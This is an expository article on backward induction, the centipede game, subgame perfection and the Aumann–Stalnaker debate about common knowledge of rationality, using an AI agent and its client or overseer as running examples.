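# Predicting a repeatedly acting AI agent's later choices from the assumption that it is rational

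## How later choices are predicted by working back from the last one

Backward induction is a method for predicting what an agent will do when it has to choose several times. The predictor works out the last choice first, uses that answer to work out the choice before it, and continues back to the present. Arthur Cayley reasoned this way in 1875 about when to stop searching. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the method in 1944 in the book that established game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is still the standard way to predict an agent's behaviour from the assumption that it is rational.

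An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps and decides at each step what to do next. Its overseer is whoever has to predict its later choices and can act on the prediction. The overseer may be the company that runs the agent, a client, or another AI system. The agent also has to predict its own later choices whenever it plans ahead.

An overseer can predict an agent's behavior from its record. If the agent has finished two hundred similar jobs without cutting corners, the overseer expects the same of the next one. This method doesn't require a theory of why the agent behaves well, but it relies on the next job resembling the old ones. It gives little help when the agent acquires a new power or reaches the last job it will do for a client.

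The alternative is to predict from the agent's goals. The overseer works out what the agent wants to achieve, lists the options it will have, and assumes that it will take the one that best serves its goals. Game theorists mean only this by "rational", so a rational agent may have generous goals or horrible ones. Predicting from goals works even for situations that have never come up before, but the overseer has to be right about both the agent's goals and its rationality. The two methods can also contradict each other, as a later example about a chain of shops will show.

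### Payoffs, best replies and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists represent an agent's preferences with numbers called payoffs. If the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, A gets the larger payoff. Payoffs need not measure money or self-interest. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, gives the example of a compassionate player, who may accept less money when the outcome is much better for somebody else. The payoffs must already include that compassion, so in that case the outcome with less money gets the higher payoff. Likewise, if an AI agent cares about its client's interests, its payoffs must include those interests and everything else it cares about before the analysis starts.

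An agent's best choice usually depends on what others do. A best reply is a choice that gives the agent at least as high a payoff as any other available choice, given what the others choose. When every party's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, the combination is a Nash equilibrium, and no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The original story has two suspects under separate questioning, but the same structure fits an AI agent and a client who exchange work for payment at the same moment, neither seeing what the other sends. Each can cooperate (deliver good work, pay in full) or defect (deliver shoddy work, hold back part of the money). The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

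| | Client cooperates | Client defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings the agent 3 instead of 2 if the client cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the client defects. Defecting is therefore the agent's best reply whatever the client does, and the same is true for the client. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) notes that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

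That holds for the one-shot game, which the two sides play only once. Playing it repeatedly with the same partner raises other problems, which come later. The forecast is also unusually easy because defection is best whatever the client does, so the overseer doesn't need to know what the agent expects of the client. In most situations those expectations matter a great deal, and then the order of moves matters too.

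### Trees and strategies

Suppose the agent delivers first and the client looks at the work before paying. A decision tree for this situation starts at a single choice node, a point where one party has to choose, with a branch for each option. Each branch leads either to another choice node or to an end point, which lists the payoffs. This tree has three choice nodes: one for the agent, one for the client after good work, and one for the client after shoddy work.

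A strategy names a choice for every node where its owner might have to move. The agent has two strategies here, and the client has four: always pay in full, always hold back, pay in full only for good work, or pay in full only for shoddy work. If the agent could count on the client to pay in full only for good work, the agent would deliver good work and both would get 2. But a client who already has the good work gets 3 by holding back and 2 by paying. Apt and Simon find just one Nash equilibrium in the sequential game as well, in which the agent defects and the client would defect after either delivery.

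A strategy covers even situations that never come up, so the client's plan says what it would do with good work even if the agent is going to deliver shoddy work. Bonanno (2015), in the open-access textbook *Game Theory*, offers several reasons for this. A cautious player may want a plan that still applies after its own mistakes in carrying it out, or may be writing instructions for a third party who could make mistakes. The strategy may instead be another player's belief about what this one would do. That last reading is the useful one for prediction, since the agent delivers shoddy work because of what it thinks the client would do with good work. A node that play does not reach if everyone does what the theory predicts is called an off-path node, and a surprising share of the theory depends on what would happen at such nodes.

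### The four-node centipede

The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, shows the method at its most striking. In the version used from here on, an AI agent and a client run a joint project and take turns to decide whether to end it or extend it. The agent chooses at nodes 1 and 3, the client at nodes 2 and 4. The payoffs are those of the four-move case in Aumann (1998), *On the Centipede Game*:

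| Where the project ends | Who chooses there | Agent gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Agent | 2 | 1 |
| Node 2 | Client | 1 | 4 |
| Node 3 | Agent | 4 | 3 |
| Node 4 | Client | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody ends it | – | 6 | 5 |

The joint total rises by 2 with every extension, from 3 at the first node to 11 if the project runs its full course. But whoever extends hands the next decision to the other side. If the other side then ends the project, the side that extended gets 1 less than if it had ended the project itself.

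Backward induction starts at the far end:

1. At node 4 the client gets 6 by ending the project and 5 by letting it run. The client ends it.
2. At node 3 the agent gets 4 by ending. Extending leads to node 4, where the client will end the project and leave the agent 3. The agent ends it.
3. At node 2 the client gets 4 by ending. Extending leads to node 3, where the agent will end the project and leave the client 3. The client ends it.
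4. At node 1 the agent gets 2 by ending. Extending leads to node 2, where the client will end the project and leave the agent 1. The agent ends it.

The project therefore ends at the first node, with 2 for the agent and 1 for the client. Both would have done better if it had ended at node 3 or node 4, or if neither side had ended it. Both sides see the whole tree and know what they are giving up, but neither can bind whoever chooses next to continue.

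A longer project doesn't help. With a hundred nodes and payoffs that grow on the same pattern, the agent and the client would get 102 and 101 by never ending it, and the argument still has the agent stop at the first node for 2. Apt and Simon, who work through a six-node version, call the solution counterintuitive and observe that people sometimes use it to question the whole approach. (People in experiments mostly do not stop at the first node either.)

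Apt and Simon give the general procedure as a short algorithm. It starts at any choice node followed only by end points, where the player who moves picks the end point with the highest payoff for them. The algorithm then copies that end point's payoffs onto the node, removes the branches below it, and repeats these steps until a single node is left. Together, the players' picks form a complete set of strategies, including choices at nodes that play never reaches.

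According to Megiddo, the essential feature of this procedure is that the decision at a node depends only on the part of the tree that starts there, not on how play reached the node. If the client is choosing at node 2, the agent has just done something the theory predicted it would not do, but the calculation for node 2 does not take this into account. The next section discusses whether that is sensible.

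Aumann argues separately for the same conclusion by examining the node before the supposed stopping point instead of the nodes after it. He assumes only that when the project starts, it is common knowledge that both sides will choose rationally at the nodes play actually reaches. (Common knowledge means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.) If node 3 were the last node play could reach, the client at node 2 would know that the agent would end the project at node 3, leaving the client 3, whereas ending it at node 2 would give the client 4. A rational client would therefore end the project at node 2, so play would never reach node 3. Similar reasoning rules out nodes 4 and 2 as the last node reached, leaving only node 1.

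The argument can be stated in a paragraph, but Aumann spends several pages on a formal proof, explaining that he had made mistakes in this area more than once. The argument also depends on the structure of the centipede game. In other game trees, rationality at the nodes reached during play is not enough to guarantee the backward-induction outcome.

The method can also be applied to a single agent that predicts its own later choices, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) do in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Their agent has circular preferences: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, and a trader will offer it up to three swaps: first A for C, then C for B, then B and a small fee for A. The trader offers the second and third swaps only if the agent accepted the one before. Even with the fee, the agent prefers having A to having B.

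If the agent judges each swap only by the two goods involved, it accepts all three and ends up paying for what it had at the start. If it works backwards, it sees that it would accept the last swap, so accepting the middle one would mean giving up C for A minus the fee. It would refuse that, so the first swap would leave it with C, and it accepts that swap and stops. The agent's goals and the offers are the same in both cases, so an overseer who knew them perfectly could still predict the wrong choices without knowing whether the agent looks ahead.

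### When the method gives a single answer

Apt and Simon state the conditions under which backward induction yields exactly one prediction. The tree must be finite, and the game must have perfect information, meaning that whoever moves knows every move made so far. There must also be no relevant ties, meaning that a player who moves at a node is not indifferent between any two end points that play can still reach from there. The centipede game meets all of these conditions.

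Backward reasoning can quickly solve a finite game even when its tree is too large to draw in practice. Bonanno describes a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings it to 100 or more wins. The tree for the first four moves alone would have about 10,000 nodes. But whoever has to move at 89 loses, since the other player can always get from there to 100. By the same logic, whoever has to move at 78 loses, as does whoever has to move at 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 or 1. The opening player therefore wins by choosing 1 and then answering any number *n* with 11 − *n*.

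Most trees have no such pattern, and then it matters whether the agent can get through the calculation at all. Balkenborg and Winter

*A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* assumes that players can carry out the backward induction calculation, and examines only what they have to know about one another's rationality. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, examines the calculation itself. In one example, a player can choose Safe, which gives 0, or Risky, after which the opponent has a long list of replies. All but the last reply give the player 1, and the last gives −1. Backward induction prescribes Safe, since the opponent will use the last reply. But a player who examines the replies one at a time, and runs out of time before reaching the last, will have found nothing wrong with Risky. The overseer's solution can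 therefore differ from what the agent has calculated by the time it moves, and the agent can act only on its own calculation.

A game can lack perfect information in ways that are easy to overlook. Seven also models a game with chess clocks, in which both players prepare while one of them is thinking, and their preparation determines which moves are open to them. Ordinary backward induction solves this game as long as both players can see how much each has prepared. He points out that the solution would no longer follow if the preparation were private.

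The most unexpected problems come from ties, where the agent gets the same payoff from two choices. In an example adapted from Bonanno, an agent chooses between two projects. In the plain project, the client then picks between payoffs of (2,1) and (0,0), with the agent's payoff listed first, and a rational client picks (2,1). In the ambitious project, the client can either accept (3,1) or hand the decision back to the agent, who then picks between (1,2) and (1,0). The agent gets 1 either way, so its rationality does not determine which it picks.

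If the agent would pick (1,2), the client would hand the decision back, and the ambitious project would be worth only 1 to the agent. The agent therefore starts with the plain project and gets 2. If the agent would pick (1,0), the client would settle for (3,1), so the agent starts with the ambitious project and gets 3. The method thus gives two predictions that differ from the first move onwards. Which one it gives depends on a choice that the agent is indifferent about, at a node that play doesn't reach under either prediction.

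Megiddo argues that ties can't be removed by changing the payoffs slightly, as mathematicians often do with degenerate cases. The change may be tiny for the indifferent player, but other players respond to the choice it produces, and their response can matter a lot to everyone, including the indifferent player. He suggests that players break ties in favour of those who have treated them in a friendly way. If that is right, predicting what an agent will do when its goals don't settle the choice requires knowing how others have treated it.

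Apt and Simon show that, even when there are ties, all the predictions give the same payoffs if, whenever one player is indifferent between two of its strategies given what the others do, all the other players are indifferent too. Games of pure conflict such as chess satisfy this condition. The game with the agent and its two projects does not, because the agent is indifferent between (1,2) and (1,0), but the client gets 2 from the first and 0 from the second.

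### Empty threats

Nash equilibria and backward induction give the same opening move in the centipede game. They can give different answers in other games, which matters to anyone who has to deal with threats. Bonanno gives the example of a market with one incumbent firm that makes $5 million a year. A newcomer can enter, or stay out and earn $1 million elsewhere. If it enters, the incumbent can fight a price war, which leaves both with nothing, or share the market, which gives each $2 million.

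In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the incumbent's strategy is to fight and the newcomer stays out. Each of these strategies is a best reply to the other. The newcomer does better by staying out than by entering against an incumbent that will fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight a newcomer that stays out, because it never has to carry out the plan. But once the newcomer has entered, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 2 from sharing, so its threat is empty, and a newcomer who understands the incumbent's goals ignores it.

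Reinhard Selten addressed this problem with a stricter definition of equilibrium. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the strategies are best replies to one another in the whole game and in every part of it that can be played as a game by itself. The incumbent's decision after entry is one such part, and fighting is not a best reply there. For finite trees with perfect information, Apt and Simon prove that backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

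The centipede shows the difference between Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection. It has four Nash equilibria if each side picks a definite strategy. In all of them, the agent ends the project at node 1 and the client would end it at node 2. They differ only in what the two sides would do at nodes 3 and 4. Only the equilibrium in which both sides would end the project at every node is subgame perfect.

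Subgame perfection is a better guide for an overseer than Nash equilibrium, because an overseer can act and needs to predict how the agent would respond. Suppose an AI agent announces that it will abandon a job if the client inspects the work halfway. A Nash equilibrium in which the client never inspects can't be used to predict what the agent would do after an inspection. To decide whether to inspect, the client needs to know what the agent would prefer to do at that point. If it would rather finish the job, the client can go ahead with the inspection.

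Selten extended the market example to a chain store with branches in several towns, where predicting from the chain's record and predicting from its goals give conflicting predictions. Suppose there are two towns, each with a potential newcomer, and the newcomers decide one after the other. In Bonanno's version, the chain warns the first newcomer that it will fight because the second is watching. If a fight scared the second newcomer off, the chain would make 0 + 5 = $5 million, compared with 2 + 2 = $4 million from sharing in both towns. The chain is assuming that the second newcomer will predict its behavior from its record.

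The first newcomer replies that fighting her would not deter the second newcomer. The second town is the last, so the chain will have no later newcomers to deter. Whatever happened in the first town, it will earn nothing in the second by fighting and $2 million by sharing, so it will share. A second newcomer who predicts the chain's choices from its goals will therefore enter even after a fight in the first town. That fight would leave the chain with a total of 0 + 2 = $2 million instead of $4 million, so it shares in both towns.

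The newcomer is right under the stated assumptions, but those assumptions are strong. Bonanno notes that the chain's argument about reputation works only if the players have some uncertainty, and a perfect-information game of this kind allows none. An observer can learn from an agent's record only if the observer doesn't already know what the agent wants and how it chooses.

### The five premises

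A prediction by backward induction rests on five premises.

1. *The agent chooses rationally at every node.* This includes the off-path nodes. In the centipede the agent's opening move depends on what would happen at nodes 2, 3 and 4, and play gets to none of them.

2. *The agent and the others expect rational choice at later nodes.* At node 4 it is enough that the client is rational. At node 3 the agent has to expect that. At node 2 the client has to expect the agent to be rational and to have that expectation, and node 1 adds another layer. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, covers trees of any length at a stroke by assuming common knowledge of rationality, and proves that the backward-induction outcome follows. Balkenborg and Winter trim the requirement: what each player has to know is that players are rational at later nodes, and earlier nodes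 don't come into it. The expectation has to be fairly firm, though. If the payoffs measure how strongly each side cares, so that one can weigh them by probabilities, then at node 3 the agent does better to extend as soon as it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the client will extend at node 4. The same threshold is enough to justify extending at nodes 1 and 2.

3. *The agent chooses afresh at each node, by stable preferences.* Its preferences do not shift along the way, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume explicitly, and no earlier plan or promise holds it back. An agent that sticks to a plan even when it would now prefer something else is making a resolute choice. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but argues that rationality does not demand resoluteness, since it applies to single actions and not to whole courses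 of action. A great deal hangs on this. If the client were known to keep to a plan of extending throughout, the agent's best reply would be to extend throughout as well, for payoffs of 6 and 5.

4. *The tree is finite and known.* There is a last node, and everyone knows where it is and what the options are on the way there. Without a last node the reasoning has nowhere to start. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add a reason for insisting that the agent know the tree in advance: if a trader exploits someone by knowing more about the coming offers, the victim's loss is no sign of irrationality.

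5. *The agent's goals are known.* So are those of everyone else who moves. Change a single payoff in the centipede, so that the client gets 7 instead of 5 when the project runs its full course. The client now extends at node 4, the agent therefore extends at node 3 (6 against 4), the client at node 2 (7 against 4) and the agent at node 1 (6 against 2). An overseer who was wrong about that one number would be wrong about every move.

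## Can rationality be assumed after an irrational move?

In the centipede, the agent ends the project at node 1 because of what the client would do at node 2. But the client chooses at node 2 only if the agent has extended the project at node 1, which backward induction rules out for a rational agent. The prediction for the first move therefore depends on how the client would treat an agent that had just proved the prediction wrong. Critics argue that the client would then have no good reason to keep assuming that the agent is rational. Rabinowicz's *Backward induction in games* dates this criticism to the late 1980s and attributes it mainly to Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit with Robert Sugden. Game theorists call the difficulty the backward induction paradox.

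### The paradox step by step

Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use a centipede with three nodes. It is the earlier project without the client's decision at node 4, and each of the client's payoffs is 1 lower:

| Where the project ends | Who chooses there | Agent gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Agent | 2 | 0 |
| Node 2 | Client | 1 | 3 |
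| Node 3 | Agent | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody ends it | – | 3 | 5 |

The first three steps below are ordinary backward induction. The trouble starts at step 4.

1. At node 3 the agent would end the project, for 4 instead of 3.
2. At node 2 the client would expect that and end the project, for 3 instead of 2.
3. At node 1 the agent expects that and ends the project, for 2 instead of 1.
4. So if the client ever does choose at node 2, the agent has made a move that no rational agent with those expectations would make.
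5. Step 2 relied on the client's confidence in the agent's rationality. At node 2 the client has evidence against it.
6. Suppose the client now sees a chance *p* that the agent will extend again at node 3. Extending is then worth 2 + 3*p* to the client, and ending is worth 3. If *p* is more than one third, the client should extend.
7. Suppose the agent at node 1 sees a chance *q* that the client will react in this way. Extending, with the intention of ending at node 3, is worth 1 + 3*q* to the agent, and ending at once is worth 2. If *q* is more than one third, the agent should extend.

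By step 7, the move that looked irrational in step 4 may have been rational, but that doesn't settle what the client should think. An agent that extends at node 1 because it hopes to seem irrational will end the project at node 3, and a client that is fooled into extending at node 2 gets 2 instead of 3. If the client suspects this, it ends the project at node 2, and then the agent should have stopped at node 1. We therefore can't be sure that a rational agent will stop at node 1, but the argument doesn't prove that it will extend either.

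Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, describe what the second mover can conclude in a similar game. Either the first mover has made a mistake, or she doubts whether the second mover is rational or is unsure what he expects her to do later. Rationality wasn't common knowledge in either case, but the second mover's best reply depends on which explanation is correct. In the game above, an agent that merely misjudged the client would still end the project at node 3, so the client should end it first. The client gains from extending only if the agent is likely to make another mistake.

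Binmore's version of the objection goes back to *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), where he called attention to games in which one player's move may give the others valuable information. He later restated the objection in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. A rational player stays on the predicted path because of what he estimates would happen if he left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence when planning their response. A model of a player therefore has to allow for both rational and irrational behavior.

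*Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1995) shows that players can't maintain a common belief in rationality throughout every possible play of the game. If they can lose that belief during play, it can be rational to depart from the subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if they all shared the belief at the start. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (Bicchieri, 1988) also connects the paradoxes of backward induction with the assumption of common knowledge, which game theorists had generally thought necessary for solving such games.

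In *The Backward Induction Paradox*, Pettit and Sugden (1989) considered a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Backward induction implies that both players defect in every round. Pettit and Sugden found this implausible, since a player might cooperate early on to signal that it is willing to keep cooperating. They challenged the assumption that the players will still believe in each other's rationality in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) offers a repair that requires only that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. This weaker assumption is easy to grant before the first move, but harder to grant for a client at node 2 who has just seen what looks like an irrational move.

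Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, find the same mistake in several well-known paradoxes. One is the argument that two identical agents should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they will reason alike, so whatever one does, the other will do too. Both will do the same thing if both do what is rational, but it doesn't follow that if one departed from the rational choice, the other would too. Backward induction involves a similar step when it assumes that the client would remain certain of the agent's rationality at node 2, even though that certainty was the reason for thinking play would never get there. Most game theorists consider the prisoner's dilemma argument settled once someone has pointed out the mistake. For backward induction, Dekel and Gul report, game theorists agree on what the mistake is but disagree about how to fix it.

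### One agent that moves twice

The client's suspicion at node 2 matters only because the agent is going to move again. Asheim and Brunnschweiler show this by giving node 3 to a new player who has the same payoffs as the agent. If the client gets to choose at node 2, it has learned something odd about the player at node 1, but nothing about the player at node 3, provided it regards the two players' choices as independent. It still expects the project to end at node 3, so it ends the project at node 2. The player at node 1 foresees this and stops immediately. Adding the new player removes the paradox without changing the tree or the payoffs.

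They turn this into a general procedure for eliminating strategies. Each party starts out certain that the others will use only strategies that haven't been eliminated, but treats no strategy as impossible. With three separate players, the procedure eliminates extending at node 3 first, then at node 2, then at node 1. With one agent at nodes 1 and 3, it stops after the first round. The agent won't plan to extend twice, but it may plan to extend once and then stop, and the client may plan to extend at node 2. The client can be certain at the start that the agent will end the project at node 1 and still believe that, if the agent extends instead, it will probably extend again. That second belief determines what the client does at node 2.

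Reinhard Selten had already avoided the problem by using separate players. He treated each of a player's decision nodes as if it belonged to a different player, so that one of his equilibrium concepts would agree with backward induction. For an overseer, the important condition is that the players are independent. A strange move by an AI agent at node 1 is little evidence about node 3 if an unrelated system handles node 3. But if the two systems are copies of the same model, they are separate players only formally, and the client would be right to draw conclusions about one from the other.

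### What Aumann proved

The critics' conclusion conflicts with Aumann's theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*. Understanding how both sides can have reasonable arguments requires his definitions.

He represents what everyone knows with a list of possible states. Apt and Simon suggest thinking of a state as a situation in which there is complete information about the players' strategies, so each state fixes what everyone would do at every node. In a given state, a player can rule out some of the other states, but perhaps not all. The player knows a fact if it holds in every state the player can't rule out. Players always know their own strategies.

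A choice at a node is rational, in Aumann's sense, if the player doesn't know of another choice that would bring a higher payoff from that node on. Balkenborg and Winter write this with *f* for the choices that the players would actually make. Player *i* is rational at a node if there is no option *a* for which *i* knows that

*h*(*a*, later choices in *f*) > *h*(*i*'s own choice in *f*, later choices in *f*),

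where *h* is *i*'s payoff in the part of the tree that starts at that node. This is a low bar. Someone who knows nothing at all about the other players' plans can do almost anything and count as rational, as long as no other option is certain to be better. Balkenborg and Winter note that a player who weighs options by their probabilities has to meet a stricter standard. Since Aumann gets his conclusion from the weaker standard, the definition of rationality is not where he smuggles anything in.

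Aumann distinguishes two ways of being rational in a game as a whole. A player has *material rationality* if it chooses rationally at each of its nodes that play reaches. It has *substantive rationality* if it would choose rationally at all its nodes, including those it knows play won't reach. The 1995 theorem is about substantive rationality.

The proof is easiest to follow in a small game, which also serves for the counterexample below. An AI agent and a human take turns, and each can stop or continue:

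| Where play stops | Who chooses there | Agent gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Agent | 2 | 2 |
| Node 2 | Human | 1 | 1 |
| Node 3 | Agent | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | – | 3 | 3 |

There is no conflict of interest here. Both want to get to the end, and backward induction predicts that they will, for 3 each. Aumann's argument goes as follows:

1. Take any state in which substantive rationality is common knowledge. At node 3 the agent gets 0 by stopping and 3 by continuing, whatever anyone else has done. If its strategy were to stop there, it would know of a better choice, so it wouldn't be rational. Its strategy is therefore to continue.
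2. Step 1 holds in every state of this kind. When something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so the human can rule out all the other states. The human therefore knows that the agent would continue at node 3.
3. At node 2 the human gets 1 by stopping and knows that continuing would bring 3. If the human's strategy were to stop, the human would know of a better choice. So the human's strategy is to continue.
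4. The agent knows this too, by the same reasoning as in step 2. At node 1 it gets 2 by stopping and knows that continuing would bring 3. It continues.

In a longer tree, one repeats steps 2 and 3 until reaching the first node. Aumann assumed that no two end points give a player the same payoff, but Apt and Simon show that excluding relevant ties is enough. Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* proves the theorem in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

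But the players in this proof learn nothing during play. Whether the human's choice at node 2 is rational depends on what the human knew before the first move. Aumann stresses that "common knowledge" refers to the start of play. This seems harmless in the game with the human, because play goes through node 2 as everyone expects. In the centipede, however, the client in the proof judges its options at node 2 by what it knew when it was sure that it would never have to choose there.

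### Stalnaker's counterexample

Suppose it is common knowledge in the same game that the agent will stop at node 1, the human would stop at node 2, and the agent would continue at node 3. The agent gets 2 by stopping at node 1 and would get 1 by continuing, since the human would then stop. Stopping is therefore rational, and because play reaches only node 1, material rationality is common knowledge. But both players get 2 instead of the 3 that backward induction predicts. Aumann therefore needs the stronger condition, except in special cases such as the centipede.

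Whether the example also satisfies the stronger condition depends on whether it would be rational for the human to stop at node 2. Under Aumann's definition, it would not be. The human knows that the agent would continue at node 3, so the human knows that continuing is worth 3 and stopping only 1.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives a different answer. What matters for him is what the human would know on actually having to choose at node 2. By then the agent would have done something that the human had been certain it wouldn't do, and the human might have changed its mind about the agent. Pacuit and Roy present his model, which has five states:

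| State | Agent at node 1 | Human at node 2 | Agent at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stops | would stop | would continue |
| 2 | continues | stops | would continue |
| 3 | continues | stops | would stop |
| 4 | continues | continues | continues |
| 5 | continues | continues | stops |

The agent always knows which state it is in. So does the human, except that the human can't tell state 2 from state 3.

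State 1 is the actual state. Stalnaker tests whether the human would choose rationally at node 2 by looking at the closest state in which play reaches that node. This is state 2, which differs only in the agent's first move. The agent would still continue at node 3, but the human can no longer be sure of this because they cannot rule out state 3. Continuing would give the human 3 in state 2 and 0 in state 3, while stopping would give 1. The human doesn't know that continuing is better, so stopping is rational.

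The agent passes the test too. At node 1 it knows that the human would stop, so it prefers 2 to 1. For node 3, the closest state is state 4, where it continues and gets 3. Both players would therefore choose rationally at every node if play reached it. In state 1 both know which state they are in, so this is also common knowledge. The result is (2,2).

The human's doubt is mistaken in this model. The agent would have continued at node 3 and both would have got 3. It is still a doubt with a reason behind it. The human knew at the start that the agent expected the human to stop at node 2. An agent that expects this and continues anyway throws away 2 in return for 1, and the human may wonder what such an agent will do next. The agent knows that the human would wonder, so it stops, and in stopping it confirms what everybody expected. (The human could also read the surprising move as an invitation,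 which would lead to a happier result. Which reading is better is the subject of the next section.)

Stalnaker's model uses Aumann's weak standard of rationality, so the mere possibility of state 3 is enough to justify the human's stopping at node 2. A human who weighs probabilities needs much more doubt. If the chance that the agent will continue at node 3 is *p*, continuing at node 2 is worth 3*p*, so the human should stop only if *p* is below one third. The human would then have to believe that the agent will probably ruin the outcome for both of them at node 3, for no benefit to itself, which is a lot to infer from one unexpected move. But the agent doesn't need to be sure that the human will infer this, because it does better to stop at node 1 as soon as it thinks the human is more likely than not to stop at node 2.

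In the centipede game, doubts about the agent's rationality can keep the project going and leave both sides better off, but here they make both sides worse off. An overseer therefore can't correct for the paradox by assuming that real agents will cooperate more than backward induction predicts.

### Two readings of the same "if"

*Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2000) set out to reconcile the two results. Halpern recalls a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated, as a theorem, that it does not. They appeared to be using the same definitions, and both had correct proofs.

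Aumann and Stalnaker would both say that a player is substantively rational if, for every node, the player would be rational there if play were to reach it. This definition relies on a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen under a condition that may not hold, and Halpern argues that the two interpret it differently.

The ordinary "if ... then" of logic doesn't work here, because it makes a conditional true whenever the condition is false. Dekel and Gul show the problem with an example from Bonanno. An agent can take either $100 or nothing. Being rational, it won't take nothing, so the statement "if it takes nothing, it gets at least $1,000" counts as true. But a rational agent doesn't take $100 when another choice would bring at least $1,000, so it won't take the $100 either, which leaves it with no choice it can make.

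Halpern instead uses a rule that picks, for each state and node, the closest state in which play reaches that node. The rule must satisfy three plausible conditions. Play must reach the node in the state the rule picks. If play already reaches the node in the original state, the rule must pick the original state. Everyone's strategy from that node on must also stay the same. Stalnaker's model meets all three conditions, so they aren't enough to guarantee backward induction.

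Halpern then adds a condition on beliefs. After a surprise, a player may consider possible only those ways of playing the rest of the game that the player already considered possible before it. With this condition, common knowledge of rationality again implies backward induction, even on Stalnaker's reading of the conditional. The proof, like Aumann's, works back from the last node. At each step, the condition ensures that a player who is surprised to be choosing there is still certain that everyone will play by backward induction from then on.

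Stalnaker's example violates the added condition at one point. In state 1 the human is certain that the agent would continue at node 3, but in state 2 the human considers it possible that the agent would stop there. Pacuit and Roy explain that Aumann's theorem is the special case in which a surprise neither creates nor removes doubts about the rest of the game.

Aumann and Stalnaker agree on the logic, and their disagreement doesn't depend on what "rational" means. They differ only on whether a player who has just been wrong about an agent may become less sure of what the agent will do next. People do this all the time in everyday life, and it would be odd to call them irrational for it. Stalnaker's reading seems more natural for a game that takes place over time, while Aumann's suits a situation in which everyone chooses a complete strategy in advance and sticks with it whatever happens.

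### Knowing about later choices only

Balkenborg and Winter call their weaker requirement, which concerns only later nodes, forward knowledge of rationality. In a game with two nodes, it means that the first player is rational and knows that the second player is rational. In the game with the human, the agent has to be rational at node 1 and know that the human is rational at node 2 and knows that the agent is rational at node 3.

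They show that forward knowledge of rationality is sufficient for backward induction and, in a certain sense, necessary. If another condition mentions only the players' rationality and what they know about it, and it guarantees backward induction in every game with the same order of moves, then it must imply forward knowledge of rationality. A particular game may require less. If the first player has an option that is best whatever the second player does, it is enough that both are rational, and neither has to know anything about the other. An overseer dealing with one specific game tree may therefore need only weaker assumptions.

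The result also helps identify what went wrong when play departs from backward induction. Either the first player wasn't rational, or it didn't know that everyone would choose rationally later. Assuming common knowledge of rationality doesn't allow this diagnosis, because common knowledge can fail in ways that don't affect play.

Balkenborg and Winter suspect that the contradictions other authors had found come from what players know about *past* choices. In the centipede, the client at node 2 can't believe both that the agent's first move was rational and that rationality was common knowledge all along. But the client can consistently believe that the agent blundered at node 1 and would choose well at node 3. To allow for this when an agent moves several times, they treat rationality as a property of each decision rather than of the player, so the same agent may be rational at one node and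 irrational at another.

This shows that the client's beliefs can be consistent, but not that they are reasonable. An agent's decisions usually have common causes, such as its goals, training and habits of reasoning, and a fault in any of these is likely to affect more than one decision. A client who judges each decision by itself needs some reason to think that whatever went wrong at node 1 won't go wrong at node 3. In a centipede game with a hundred nodes, the chain of knowledge also has to run through ninety-nine later decisions.

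### The exchange between Binmore and Aumann

Binmore and Aumann debated the theorem in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 1996. Two years later, Aumann restated the paradox as the central argument in the debate, called it unsound and cited his reply to Binmore.

His definitions suggest why. He assumes that everyone knows, at the start of play, how each player would choose at every node. The agent relies on this knowledge at node 1 and ends the project, so node 2 is never reached and nothing the agent relied on turns out to be false. The knowledge would be gone if the agent had extended the project, but that is no objection to using it at node 1. According to Binmore, Aumann admits that the conclusion is counterintuitive in some games and says this is because people don't appreciate how strong his assumptions are.

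Binmore doesn't dispute the proof, but he thinks the literature on backward induction analyzes the wrong models, even though it rarely makes mistakes in analyzing them. He objects especially to Aumann's insistence that the theorem implies nothing about what players would do off the predicted path. Binmore argues that if we can't say anything about that, we can't say that staying on the path is rational either, because judging a choice requires asking what would have happened after a different one.

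Binmore supports this with a three-node centipede. It has a Nash equilibrium in which the first player ends the game at once, while the second player would extend with a probability of one third. This makes the first player indifferent between ending and extending, so although she ends the game, extending would be just as rational. (The payoffs in the table at the start of this section give the same figure, since extending is then worth 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2.) He holds that common knowledge of rationality doesn't exclude this equilibrium, and that it is the one worth studying.

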